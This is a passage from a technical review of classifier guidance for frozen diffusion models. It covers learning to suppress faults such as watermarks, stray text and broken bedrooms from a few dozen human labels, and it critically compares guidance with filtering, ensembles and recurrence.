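Learned classifiers weaken in the same way. Khilar's noise-aware classifier for ten kinds of object was right for 85% of nearly clean test images, 64% at α_t = 0.5 and 34% at α_t = 0.06. Part of this decline occurs because much of the image is still undecided at high noise, as the restarts show. For half of the images, whether they would show a vehicle or an animal was determined by about α_t = 0.15, but their exact class only by about 0.45. If flaws follow the same order, guidance would affect the layout of a room earlier in sampling than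 the lettering of a watermark.

An exact classifier's gradient would shrink by itself in the early, noisy steps, but a learned classifier may output a sizeable gradient there that is mostly error. Kim and colleagues therefore switch on their guidance against floating material only in the later, cleaner steps.

Large guidance strengths are another reason to skip guidance at some steps. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) reports that classifier-free guidance reduces variety at high noise levels and adds little at low ones. Restricting guidance to the middle levels improved FID from 2.27 to 1.70 with 64 sampling steps. Fading it in and out did no better than switching it on and off. Chen and colleagues instead learn a separate strength for each step by comparing the sampler's output with the strengthened target. They report a better balance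 between matching the prompt and FID than with a constant strength.

Limiting accurate guidance to a window of steps weakens the reweighting, because the omitted steps would have contributed to it. In a toy problem with six classes, Khilar corrected the class proportions during only the noisier or only the cleaner part of generation. At one split point, guiding only the noisier part achieved 79% of the full correction, and guiding only the cleaner part achieved 43%. A similar test on photographs was too noisy to settle where guidance matters most, so the best window for a particular flaw still has to be found by experiment.

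## Guidance from a classifier trained on clean samples

A noise-aware classifier must learn to recognise a flaw at every noise level, which is hard with only a few dozen labels. Training on clean photographs is easier, because a freely available image network that already recognises shapes and textures can be adapted with few examples. Yoon and colleagues did this for several tasks, including the watermarked churches. They took ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, gave it new final layers with a single output, and trained it on their good/bad labels. Training all the layers worked better than training only the new ones.

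Comparable classifiers for noised images are rarer and take a lot of compute to train. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the training time at more than 200 GPU hours for an ImageNet classifier at 128 by 128 pixels.

Stable Diffusion and the church model are latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed code of the image and then use a separate network, the decoder, to turn the finished code into pixels. This adds another difficulty, because a noise-aware classifier would have to classify noised codes, and a network pretrained on photographs is a poor starting point for that. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by training their classifier on finished images.

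*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026), like much of the literature, calls this approach training-free guidance because the classifier is often already trained. Using human labels still requires training a classifier, but only on clean samples.

### Replacing the noisy sample with the denoised estimate

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, explain why a clean-sample classifier guides poorly when it reads x_t directly: the noisy images that occur during sampling are unlike the clean images it learned from. Their remedy is to evaluate the classifier on the denoised estimate x̂_0, which the sampler can compute at every step anyway. In the form that Yoon and colleagues use, the corrected noise is

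ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − ω · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log r(x̂_0)

The gradient is still taken with respect to x_t, since x_t is what the sampler can change. The rest of the step is the same as with a noise-aware classifier, except that backpropagation must run through both the classifier and the diffusion network to reach x_t. In a latent model, the decoder first turns x̂_0 into pixels for the classifier, so the gradient also passes back through the decoder.

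Ma and colleagues guided an ImageNet diffusion model with a ready-made ResNet classifier. FID was 8.61 when the classifier was given the noisy sample and 7.17 when it was given the denoised estimate (lower is better). A noise-aware classifier scored 8.27 in the same set-up, so the ready-made one did better only with the denoised estimate. Ma and colleagues also found that the ready-made classifier's confidence matched its accuracy more closely at high noise.

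*TFG* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result on CIFAR-10. Guidance from a noise-aware classifier produced the requested class 85% of the time, according to a separate classifier, compared with 52% for the paper's best method using a clean-sample classifier without extra passes. This experiment measured obedience to a label while the earlier one measured realism, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Ye and colleagues also tried using a noise-aware classifier as if it were a clean-sample classifier, with its noise level fixed at 0. It produced much less messy images than an ordinary clean-sample classifier. Training on noisy images evidently improves a classifier's gradients even when its input is the denoised estimate.

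### What backpropagation through the diffusion network adds

By the chain rule, the push is the classifier's gradient at x̂_0 multiplied by the derivative of x̂_0 with respect to x_t. Ye and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly trained diffusion network, this derivative is

√α_t / (1 − α_t) · Cov(x_0 | x_t)

where Cov(x_0 | x_t) is the covariance of the clean samples compatible with x_t. It records how much each pixel still varies among those samples and which pixels vary together. Suppose that all compatible images show the same tower but only some have a logo. The covariance then lets through a push to remove the logo and blocks a push to change the tower. It also links pixels, so a push against one part of the logo acts on the rest of it.

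In the toy case, where clean samples are −1 or +1, the covariance is the variance 1 − x̂_0². At x_t = 0.2 and α_t = 0.36, the derivative is 0.9375 × 0.966 = 0.905. Near x_t = 2, where the clean sample is almost certainly +1, it falls to 0.084.

Taking the gradient through the diffusion network requires a lot of computation, but it can improve accuracy. In one test by Ye and colleagues, accuracy was 65.8% with this method, compared with 36.2% when the gradient stopped at x̂_0.

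### The average outcome may resemble no outcome

At x_t = 0 in the toy case, the clean sample is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The denoised estimate is their average, 0, which is not a possible clean sample. If people accept +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, exact guidance needs the mean of r over the two outcomes, which is 0.5. The substitute uses the classifier's output at 0 instead. In general, it replaces the mean of r with r at the mean:

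E[ r(x_0) | x_t ] ≈ r( E[ x_0 | x_t ] )

The labels don't determine the right-hand side here, because people judged only samples at −1 and +1. A classifier could output 0.05 or 0.95 at 0 and still classify every clean sample correctly.

The difference between the two sides is called the Jensen gap. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that the approximation is exact only when the function being averaged is affine, meaning its graph is a straight line or a flat plane. In the toy case, r(x) = 0.5 + 0.4x would give exactly the right push. A real classifier usually ends in a sigmoid, which is curved. The table uses the sigmoid that passes through 0.1 at x = −1 and 0.9 at x = +1, with α_t = 0.36 and ω = 1.

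| Noisy value x_t | Denoised estimate | Exact push | Push through the denoised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.954 | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.185 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.038 | 0.020 |

The guidance is too strong while the outcome is uncertain and too weak once it is nearly determined, so no single value of ω corrects both errors. At x_t = 0, the classifier's output happens to be exactly right, but the guidance is still 37% too strong. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) makes the general point that an estimate can be accurate in value and still have a poor gradient.

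The error is larger if people accept both values with probability 0.9 but the classifier rejects the "blurred" value in between. For example, r(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x² is 0.9 at both outcomes and 0.1 at 0. The exact push is zero everywhere because every possible clean sample is equally acceptable, but the approximate push at x_t = 0.2 is 2.11 towards +1. The classifier correctly gives the blurred value, 0.185, a low score because it is not a normal sample, but the sampler would never have produced that value.

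Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no mathematical guarantees. No fast, exact method can replace it in every case. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves a lower bound for a related problem, reconstructing a signal from noisy measurements. The bound implies that methods for that problem must in general either miss the exact distribution or take prohibitively long. How far the finished samples stray from the censored distribution depends on how errors in the guidance combine over many steps.

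The approximation usually improves as noise falls, because the compatible clean samples become more alike and their average looks more like one of them. High noise also amplifies errors in the predicted noise, which enter x̂_0 multiplied by √(1 − α_t) / √α_t. This factor is about 0.1 at α_t = 0.99 and about 10 at α_t = 0.01.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, argue that networks that output the clean sample are therefore easier to guide. The formula alone does not prove this, since noise is also easier to predict when the sample is almost entirely noise. Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained networks that differed only in what they predicted on points along two crossing lines in a 512-dimensional space, and applied strong guidance. With clean-sample prediction, 93.3% of the generated points stayed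 close to the lines, compared with 0.5% for noise prediction.

The difference was smaller for photographs of birds. When both models reached a classifier accuracy of about 26.6%, FID against real images of the target species was 32.9 for the model that predicts clean images and 38.1 for the one that predicts noise. The models also differed in size, and one worked on pixels while the other worked on compressed codes, so the output type may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason for caution with the models that Yoon and colleagues steered, whose formulas all start from predicted noise.

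### Backward guidance

Bansal and colleagues call the procedure described so far forward guidance. They found that it sometimes produced realistic images that did not satisfy the condition. Raising the guidance strength pushed images away from realistic ones faster than the denoiser could bring them back. They therefore added backward guidance, which improves the denoised estimate directly and then calculates the noise consistent with it.

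Yoon and colleagues adapt it in three stages. First, they compute a new denoised estimate from the noise ε̂ that forward guidance has already corrected:

x̂_fwd = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

Starting from x̂_fwd, they take B steps of gradient ascent on log r, which lead to a new estimate x̂_bwd. Finally, they solve the mixing formula for the noise:

ε̂_bwd = (x_t − √α_t · x̂_bwd) / √(1 − α_t)

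The sampler then takes its usual step with ε̂_bwd. If the ascent moved the denoised estimate by Δ, the noise estimate changes by −√(α_t / (1 − α_t)) · Δ. The multiplier's magnitude is about 0.1 at α_t = 0.01 and about 10 at α_t = 0.99, so the same Δ changes the noise estimate far more in the late, clean steps.

Each ascent step takes relatively little compute, because its gradient passes only through the classifier and not through the diffusion network. Bypassing the network also removes the covariance, which held back changes to which the base model assigns zero probability. In the toy case at x_t = 0.2, forward guidance with the sigmoid classifier already moves the estimate from 0.185 to 1.033, slightly past +1, the only good value. Five ascent steps of size 0.1 then move it to 1.128, because the classifier's output keeps rising past +1 and nothing in the ascent indicates that no samples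 lie there.

Bansal and colleagues support backward guidance mainly with example images. When they steered an ImageNet model with an object detector, forward guidance alone produced realistic pictures with objects of the wrong kind or in the wrong place, and adding backward guidance corrected these errors. With Stable Diffusion, forward guidance was already good enough, so they left backward guidance out. Yoon and colleagues used recurrence alone for the church model, but combined it with backward guidance (B = 5) for the bedroom model.

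### Recurrence

Recurrence repeats a guided step several times at the same noise level. After stepping from x_t to x_{t−1}, the sampler adds back the noise that it has just removed,

x_t ← √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · z

with a fresh random draw z, and then takes the guided step again. It moves on to the next level after R passes. Yoon and colleagues set R = 4. Bansal and colleagues introduced the repeats because guided images often had artifacts, and for complex conditions they could not always find a strength that kept the image realistic and also met the condition.

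If the score and the guidance term were exact and the steps small, recurrence would change nothing, because the guided step would turn the correct distribution at level t into the correct one at level t − 1, and adding noise would turn it back. Its benefit comes from repairing errors. Ye and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more passes remove more of the error inherited from earlier steps but accumulate more error from the current guidance. In their experiments, quality improved with the number of passes and then deteriorated, and FID was worse at about ten.

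Increasing the number of passes to four greatly improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the share of images with the requested class rose from 52.0% with one pass to 66.8% with two and 77.1% with four, approaching the 85% of the noise-aware classifier. On ImageNet, it rose from 40.9% to 59.8%. Four passes reached only 2.24% for individual bird species, which the classifier had labels for but the diffusion model did not.

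Ma and colleagues found that recurrence barely improved FID, which was 7.17, 7.06 and 7.14 with one, two and three passes, while computing time rose from 14.1 to 18.0 GPU hours. Recurrence seems to help most when a single pass leaves many samples far from the target. In Yoon and colleagues' church experiment, it lowered the share of watermarked images from 1.36% to 0.76%, or from about 34 to 19 of the 2,500 images checked.

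The cost of one noise level, counted in passes through each network, is as follows:

| Procedure | Diffusion network, forward | Diffusion network, backward | Gradients per classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise-aware classifier | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guidance through the denoised estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same with backward guidance | 1 | 1 | 1 + B |
| The same with recurrence as well | R | R | R · (1 + B) |

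The bedroom model takes 1,000 steps, so guidance with R = 4 and B = 5 requires 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes through the diffusion network for each image. Yoon and colleagues also combined five classifiers in that task, which brings the number of classifier gradients to 120,000 per image. An unguided image requires only 1,000 forward passes. The computation used for one guided image could therefore produce several complete unguided images to filter.

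### How the related methods differ

Universal guidance combines forward guidance, backward guidance and recurrence. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), an earlier related method, appeared in 2022 as a way to reconstruct images from blurred or incomplete measurements. It uses only the gradient through the denoised estimate. *FreeDoM* (2023) adds recurrence under the name "time travel", but only in the middle of sampling. In the earliest steps the denoised estimate is too blurred for guidance to have much effect, and most of the recognisable content forms later.

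Loss-guided diffusion (LGD) tries to narrow the Jensen gap by averaging r over several copies of the denoised estimate, each with Gaussian noise added, instead of evaluating the classifier once. The copies stand in for the possible clean samples. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) objects that this works in one dimension but not for images. With thousands of pixels, nearly all the copies lie on a thin shell around the estimate, where the possible clean samples are unlikely to be. For example, adding noise to a blurred image of a church does not produce a plausible clean image. Ye and colleagues found that one, two or four copies gave practically the same accuracy (65.8%, 65.2% and 64.9%), so any benefit probably comes from adding noise and not from a better average.

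A further method, MPGD, stops the gradient at the denoised estimate to save the backward pass through the diffusion network. The TFG framework of Ye and colleagues contains all five methods as special cases. It has separate settings for the gradient through the network, the gradient at the estimate, the added noise, and the numbers of ascent steps and passes. Ye and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a single pass per noise level:

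| Method | What it does with the denoised estimate | Correct class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | Takes the gradient through the diffusion network | 50.1% | 172 |
| LGD | Averages r over noisy copies | 32.2% | 102 |
| FreeDoM | Like DPS, plus recurrence (switched off here) | 34.8% | 135 |
| MPGD | Stops the gradient at the estimate | 38.0% | 88.3 |
| Universal guidance | Adds backward guidance and recurrence (recurrence off) | 45.9% | 94.2 |
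| TFG | Combines these options and searches for the best settings | 52.0% | 91.7 |

With recurrence off, FreeDoM and DPS are the same algorithm by the framework's theorem, yet their accuracies differ by 15 percentage points. The difference must come from guidance strengths and implementation details, which makes the ranking of the other methods less certain too. DPS nearly matches TFG in accuracy but has almost twice its FID, so its images match the target label about as often but are much less realistic.

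TFG finds its settings by starting with weak guidance, doubling one strength at a time and keeping the combinations that score best on small batches. This is convenient when a second classifier can do the scoring. If people do the scoring instead, every trial setting needs new labels, and the search could easily require more labels than training the classifier did.

Much of the later work applies the same step to other kinds of data. *TFG-Flow* (2025) extends it to flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, including those with data that are not purely continuous. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) applies all three parts of universal guidance to crystals. In reinforcement learning, *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) gives the general rule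 in its mean-shifting form, with any differentiable loss in place of −log r.

Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025), in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, change the procedure more substantially by running several samples in parallel, steering them by gradient and regularly favouring those with the most promising denoised estimates. With a model of aesthetic taste as the reward, their images scored 1.61 times as high as those of unguided Stable Diffusion, compared with 1.27 times for FreeDoM and 1.26 for universal guidance. Generation took about 41 times as long as without guidance.

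### Guidance as optimisation

Shen and colleagues accept that the push is not a good approximation of the exact guidance term, and explain its success in a different way. Define the loss of a noisy sample as

L_t(x_t) = −log r(x̂_0)

Each guidance step moves x_t in the direction that lowers this loss. Under certain conditions, Shen and colleagues prove that one gradient step of suitable size multiplies the loss by at most 1 − κ₁, where κ₁ is a positive number. The denoising step that follows may raise the loss again. If it does so by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − κ₂), with κ₂ smaller than κ₁, a full step multiplies the loss by at most

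(1 − κ₁) / (1 − κ₂)

With κ₁ = 0.10 and κ₂ = 0.05, this factor is 0.947, and a hundred such steps would reduce the loss to less than 0.5% of its initial value.

The conditions are demanding. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the loss to be steep wherever it is well above its minimum, which excludes a classifier that gives a sample a confident bad rating but has a flat output around it. κ₁ is also proportional to the square of the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of possible clean samples, which is their variance along the direction where they differ least. For images this variance can be close to zero, because many pixel changes, such as random scattered bright dots, occur in none of the possible clean images. The guaranteed improvement is then also close to zero. Shen and colleagues also expect the bound on the denoising step to fail early in sampling, when single steps change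 the sample a lot.

Consistent with the general picture, the loss in their measurements first oscillated and then fell quickly when a ResNet-50 trained on clean images steered an ImageNet model towards a bird species. In theory, the step size should also be proportional to √α_t, which grows as the sample becomes cleaner. The strengths previously chosen by hand in FreeDoM mostly matched this. Ye and colleagues likewise found that strengths which grow during sampling worked better than constant or shrinking ones.

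However, Shen and colleagues also show a run in which the guidance failed even though the loss fell to a low level. They attribute this to adversarial gradients, which lower the loss without producing the requested bird.

Even a real reduction in loss would not show that the sampler draws from the censored distribution. In the toy case with acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1, that distribution has 10% of its samples at −1. A perfect optimiser would move every sample away from −1, because the loss is lower at +1. Its average loss would be lower than that of exact rejection sampling, but its samples would be in the wrong proportions.

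## Training the classifier on a few dozen labels, and what the experiments found

Every form of guidance described so far needs a trained classifier, and few people will label thousands of images to get one. Yoon and colleagues trained each of their classifiers on between 20 and 200 images. They tested the method on five faults:

- a horizontal stroke through handwritten sevens, in the output of a small diffusion model that they had trained on 5,000 sevens from the MNIST collection of digits;
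- Shutterstock watermarks on churches;
- human faces in photographs of tench, which mostly show people holding up their catch;
- "broken" bedrooms;
- stray text in the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes for the prompt "A photo of a human", some of which show only text and no human.

### Collecting the labels

The labelling tool displayed a grid of generated images. The annotator clicked on the bad ones, and the rest counted as good. This let the annotator label about two images per second for stray text and one per second for bedrooms, where there were seven criteria to check.

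| Fault | Bad share without guidance | Bad images used in training | Images labelled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 11.9% | 10 | about 100 | under 2 minutes |
| Watermarks | 11.4% | 30 | about 260 (estimate) | about 3 minutes |
| Faces | 68.6% | 30 | about 220 (estimate) | at most 3 minutes |
| Broken bedrooms | 12.6% | 100 | about 900 | about 15 minutes |
| Stray text | 23.7% | 100 | about 600 | at most 5 minutes |

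The two estimates follow from how common the faults were. For example, if 11.4% of church images have a watermark, an annotator must look at about 263 images to find 30 bad ones. The method's "few dozen labels" are therefore mainly the bad images, and the rarer the fault, the more good images the annotator must look through to find them.

When a fault is very rare, the bad examples can come from outside the model. Yoon and colleagues repeated the church experiment with 30 screenshots of watermarked churches from Shutterstock in place of the generated bad examples. A classifier could have separated these screenshots from the good examples by telling real photographs from generated images, without noticing the watermarks. Guidance still cut the share of watermarked images from 11.4% to 1.4%, compared with 0.76% when the bad examples came from the model itself. They also halved ω for this test,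 which may explain part of the difference.

### A loss that penalises missed faults

A classifier trained on so few examples will make mistakes, so Yoon and colleagues chose a loss that favours one kind of mistake over the other. For a single image it is

−(1/k) · y · log c − (1 − y) · log(1 − c)

where c is the classifier's output and y is 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one. The factor k, which is greater than 1, reduces the penalty for rejecting a good image. They used k = 50 for the sevens and k = 10 for the other tasks. At k = 10, an output of 0.9 for a bad image adds 2.30 to the loss, while an output of 0.1 for a good image adds only 0.23.

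Like any weighting towards bad examples, this loss lowers the classifier's output and strengthens the push. If people would accept a church image with probability 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1. Good churches outnumber watermarked ones by 7.8 to 1, so training on equal numbers of each divides these odds by 7.8, and k divides them by a further 10. A classifier that fitted this loss perfectly would output only 0.56, and its push would be 44 times as strong as with the true probability. Even at ω = 1, guidance with such a classifier targets a stricter distribution than the censored one defined by people's verdicts.

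In practice, a large network can fit 60 images almost perfectly, and its outputs then cluster near 0 and 1 whatever the value of k. The fish task shows signs of this, since only 2.7% of the unguided model's images received an output between 0.5 and 0.8.

### Augmentation and pretraining

For the sevens and the fish, Yoon and colleagues used noise-aware classifiers with random starting weights. They augmented the training set by adding altered copies of each image, usually 10 to 20. They rotated the sevens by up to 20 degrees, and mirrored, rotated, cropped and changed the colours of the fish images.

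For the other three tasks, Yoon and colleagues used the pretrained ResNet-18 instead, without augmentation.

To find out whether pretraining mattered, they trained a noise-aware bedroom classifier from scratch. It fitted its training images, but on new ones it recognised only 70.6% of the bad images and 43.2% of the good ones. With guidance from this classifier, 15.7% of generated bedrooms were broken (standard deviation 5.3 percentage points over five trials), compared with 12.6% without guidance, so the labels brought no benefit.

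The successful bedroom classifiers were pretrained and also worked on clean images, so the test can't separate the value of pretraining from the difficulty of classifying noisy images. Training from scratch did work for the fish, with far fewer labels. A likely reason is that faces are one kind of feature, whereas "broken" ranges from bent walls to unrecognisable objects, and a hundred bad images contain only a few examples of each flaw.

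### Five classifiers for rare faults

In every task except the fish, most images were good, so labelling yielded many good examples and few bad ones. Yoon and colleagues trained five classifiers for each of these tasks. All five used the same bad images, but each had its own random selection of good ones, equal in number to the bad. The guidance then used the product of the five outputs:

r = r_1 · r_2 · r_3 · r_4 · r_5

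The product is high only if all five outputs are high. Four outputs of 0.95 and one of 0.1 give 0.08.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the five gradients add up:

∇ log r = ∇ log r_1 + ∇ log r_2 + ∇ log r_3 + ∇ log r_4 + ∇ log r_5

Five identical classifiers would guide the sampler five times as strongly as one. For a fair comparison, Yoon and colleagues therefore ran single classifiers at five times the ensemble's guidance strength: 5 instead of 1 for the sevens, 10 instead of 2 for churches and bedrooms, and 20 instead of 4 for stray text. The ensemble's nominal ω thus understates its guidance strength. If the five church classifiers agreed, ω = 2 would target p(x) · r_1(x)^10.

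With this adjustment, the product doesn't push harder on average than a single classifier. At any noisy sample, its guidance term equals the average of what the five classifiers would each contribute alone at five times the strength. The product depends less on the blind spots of any one classifier.

Suppose that only one of five classifiers detects a faint watermark, so it outputs 0.5 while the other four output 0.99. If all the logits have the same slope, the product gives a push of 4 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.54 times that slope. A single classifier at five times the strength would give 2.5 times the slope if it was the one that detects the watermark, and 0.05 times if it was any of the others, so in four cases out of five the watermark would probably stay. The product can't help with a kind of fault that none of the shared bad images contained, because all five classifiers would probably miss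 it.

| Fault | No guidance | One classifier | One classifier, all good images | Product of five | Product of five with recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 11.9% | 1.30% | 0.98% | 0.60% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks | 11.4% | 3.02% | 3.84% | 1.36% | 0.76% |
| Broken bedrooms | 12.6% | 8.68% | 8.48% | 4.56% | 1.36% |
| Stray text | 23.7% | 7.10% | 7.95% | 3.86% | 1.24% |

The percentages are the shares of bad images. For the sevens and bedrooms, the last column also includes backward guidance.

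The column "all good images" tests whether five classifiers do better only because together they learn from more good images. Yoon and colleagues trained one classifier on all the good images that the five had used, about five times as many as each had. It did slightly better than an ordinary single classifier on two tasks and worse on the other two, and it fell far short of the product on all four. The test was not quite even for churches, because the loss gave the bad images 20 times the total weight of the good ones in this version and 10 times in the others. The result was similar for stray text, where the weights matched.

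Recurrence and backward guidance made the largest difference for bedrooms, the hardest task, where they removed about 70% of the faults that the product of five had left. The lowest shares in the table come from small counts. A share of 0.42% is about ten crossed sevens among 2,500 images, and another 2,500 could easily contain five or eighteen.

Yoon and colleagues speculate that the guidance strength ω needed roughly doubles when the images become much larger, and doubles again when the model takes text prompts. They chose values of 1, 2 and 4 based on this pattern. Since they tested each variant at only one value of ω, the experiments can't confirm the pattern, and a smaller value might have worked just as well.

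### Repeated rounds for common faults

In the fish task, bad images were the majority. The base sampler here already used guidance, with an ordinary class classifier at a strength of 0.5 to make it produce tench, and the reward classifier added a second guidance term. Yoon and colleagues first considered turning the ensemble round, so that the classifiers shared the good images and had separate sets of bad ones, but found this ineffective. They used several rounds of labelling instead:

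1. Label images from the frozen sampler until there are ten good and ten bad ones, and train a classifier on them.
2. Generate new images with guidance from this classifier, and label ten good and ten bad ones among those.
3. Train a classifier on all the labels collected so far, and go back to step 2.

The share of images with a human face fell from 68.6% to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. Backward guidance and recurrence reduced it to 1.0%.

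More labels would have helped in any case, so Yoon and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same numbers of images taken all at once from the unguided sampler. With 40 images, faces remained in 10.7% of the output, compared with 7.5% after two rounds. With 60 images, faces remained in 6.8%, compared with 2.2% when the labels were collected in rounds. Training lasted equally long in both cases. Labels on guided images were evidently more useful than further labels on unguided ones, because they included faults that the current classifier had failed to prevent.

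These labels also take more work to find. In the first round, good images are scarcer, and finding ten takes about 32 images. In the second round, only 17.8% of images are bad, so finding ten bad ones takes about 56 images, and in the third round it takes about 133. The total is about 220 images, compared with about 96 for collecting 30 good and 30 bad ones directly. Both approaches therefore use the same number of training images, but this one requires more effort from the annotator. Even so, the whole procedure took no more than three minutes.

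The search becomes impractical when a fault is rare from the start. Yoon and colleagues estimate that a second round could then mean looking through about 1,000 good images to find ten bad ones.

### Guidance compared with a filter

On the fish task, Yoon and colleagues compared guidance with a threshold filter, using the first-round classifiers for both. Faces remained in 17.8% of the guided images, compared with 32.0% of the images that passed a filter threshold of 0.5 and 29.8% of those that passed 0.8.

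The acceptance rates explain why the filter did so badly. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 28.2% of all images. If 32.0% of these had faces, then accepted images with faces made up 9.0% of everything the model produced, while 68.6% of everything it produced had faces. The classifier had caught 87% of the faces but also discarded 39% of the good images. Because bad images outnumbered good ones by more than two to one, the 13% of faces it missed still made up nearly a third of the accepted set. Raising the threshold to 0.8 hardly helped, because the classifier gave most of the missed faces outputs above 0.8.

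But the two methods had different target distributions. The guidance ran at ω = 5, whose nominal target is p(x) · r(x)^5. Exact rejection sampling for that target would accept an image with r = 0.5 about 3% of the time and one with r = 0.8 about 33% of the time, whereas a threshold of 0.5 accepts both every time. A closer comparison would use a filter that accepts each image with probability r^5, or one with a threshold well above 0.8. Guidance may still have an advantage, since it uses the classifier at every noise level and can change an image before a face has formed. The experiment doesn't separate that advantage from the effect of the stricter target.

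On the bedrooms, the evidence is less favourable to guidance than Yoon and colleagues suggest. They write that filtering gave worse results than guidance with the five classifiers, but their own figures appear to support this only for the full procedure:

| Method for bedrooms | Broken images | Passes through the diffusion network per image kept |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, threshold 0.5 | 4.16% | about 1,340 forward |
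| Filter, threshold 0.8 | 2.30% | about 1,790 forward |
| Plain guidance | 4.56% | 1,000 forward, 1,000 backward |
| Guidance with backward steps and recurrence | 1.36% | 4,000 forward, 4,000 backward |

Plain guidance did no better than the lenient filter and clearly worse than the strict one. The full procedure left the fewest broken images, but a filter given that much computation could have used a higher threshold. The filter also used the average of the five outputs, while guidance used their product. Four outputs of 0.95 and one of 0.1 average 0.78, which passes a threshold of 0.5, but their product is 0.08.

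For the fish, guidance worked better than filtering and took less compute. Filtering required generating 3.5 to 3.9 complete images for each one it kept, while first-round guidance added only a small classifier's gradient to each step.

### Who judged the images, and what they judged

Yoon and colleagues did all the labelling themselves and describe no blinding, so the annotator may have known which method produced each image. This probably matters little for watermarks or faces. For broken bedrooms, the annotator must decide how crooked a wall may be, and expectations could affect that judgment.

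Checking the results took far more labelling than producing them. Each percentage for the fish is based on 5,000 generated images and each percentage for the other faults on 2,500, whereas the final fish classifier was trained on 60. Yoon and colleagues list this as a limitation. For anyone who copies the method, three minutes of labelling may be enough to correct a model but not to measure how well the correction worked. If 0.76% of images have a watermark, a sample of 100 will contain none 47% of the time. Even if the true share were three times as high, the sample would contain none about 10% of the time.

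Yoon and colleagues did not measure variety, which they regard as harder to quantify than the share of bad images. Instead, they published large sets of unselected samples and judged by eye that the ensemble had not noticeably reduced variety. This leaves a considerable gap, because a sampler that produced the same flawless church every time would have a bad share of 0%. Guidance from five classifiers at ω = 2 is strong enough that some loss of variety is plausible. One direct test would compare the variety of the guided images with that of unguided images that people had accepted.

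The evaluation also counted every bad image equally. Yoon and colleagues had the impression that the bedrooms still broken under guidance were less severely broken than those from the unguided model, though they describe this observation as subjective. If they are right, the share of bad images understates the improvement.

### Structural designs

Kim and colleagues steered a frozen copy of TopoDiff, a diffusion model by Mazé and Ahmed (2022) that generates a layout of material for a structure from the loads on it and the points where it is fixed. TopoDiff already uses surrogate models, networks that predict physical properties, to steer its designs, but some still have the boundary faults and floating material that the two classifiers target.

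Kim and colleagues chose 100 combinations of loads and supports at random and generated three designs for each with each method. A human evaluator checked all 900 designs. Guidance with the first classifiers reduced boundary faults from 48.3% to 31.3%. Kim and colleagues also trained second-stage classifiers on human-labelled guided designs and averaged their outputs with those of the first, which reduced boundary faults to 28.7%. Floating material was much less common without guidance. It rose slightly to 7.3% with the first classifiers and fell to 4.67% with both.

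Only the first drop in boundary faults, from about 145 to 94 designs out of 300, is too large to be explained by chance. The second round removed about eight more, a difference smaller than the reported spreads of 3.5 and 5.0 percentage points. It also reduced the number of designs with floating material from about 22 to 14, which could also be chance. Kim and colleagues conclude from these figures that a second round helps. The fish experiment is better evidence for that, because its effects were larger and it compared repeated rounds with an equal number of ordinary labels.

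The improvement was also much smaller than for images. Boundary faults fell by about 40% after two rounds, whereas the share of bad images fell by around 90% or more in the five image tasks with the full procedure. This may be because a watermark looks much the same on every church, while the right place for material to meet a support changes with every design problem. The classifier therefore has to learn how the structure relates to its supports, which is difficult with few examples.

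In selected examples, stronger guidance attached the material more firmly to its supports, and using both classifiers fixed designs that had both faults. Kim and colleagues report no noticeable loss of diversity but, like Yoon and colleagues, give no measurement of it.

When a fault has a clear physical definition, an alternative to human labels is to build the requirement into the generator. *HPG-Diff* (2026), a diffusion model that does this for the same kind of design problem, reports floating material ratios of 2.90% on familiar kinds of problem and 2.44% on unfamiliar ones. Kim and colleagues used different test problems, so these figures don't show which method is better. The advantage of human labels is that they can correct a finished model and work for faults that people recognise but find hard to define.

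### Robot policies

Many robots now use diffusion policies, which are diffusion models that generate a short sequence of movements from what the robot currently observes. *PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) steers a frozen diffusion policy with a classifier trained on binary labels. These labels record whether the robot completed its task, not a human's judgment. Each label covers a whole run, even though most of the movements in a failed run were probably harmless, and human labels share this problem.

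Wang and colleagues divide each run into short chunks of observations and movements. One network learns a weight for each chunk and predicts the run's success or failure from the weighted average. Chunks with a high weight count as relevant to success if the run succeeded and relevant to failure if it failed. The remaining chunks, more than ten times as numerous, count as irrelevant. A second, smaller classifier learns to sort single chunks into these three groups, and its gradients steer the policy. To get enough varied failures, Wang and colleagues collected runs from earlier, less capable versions of the policy as well as later ones.

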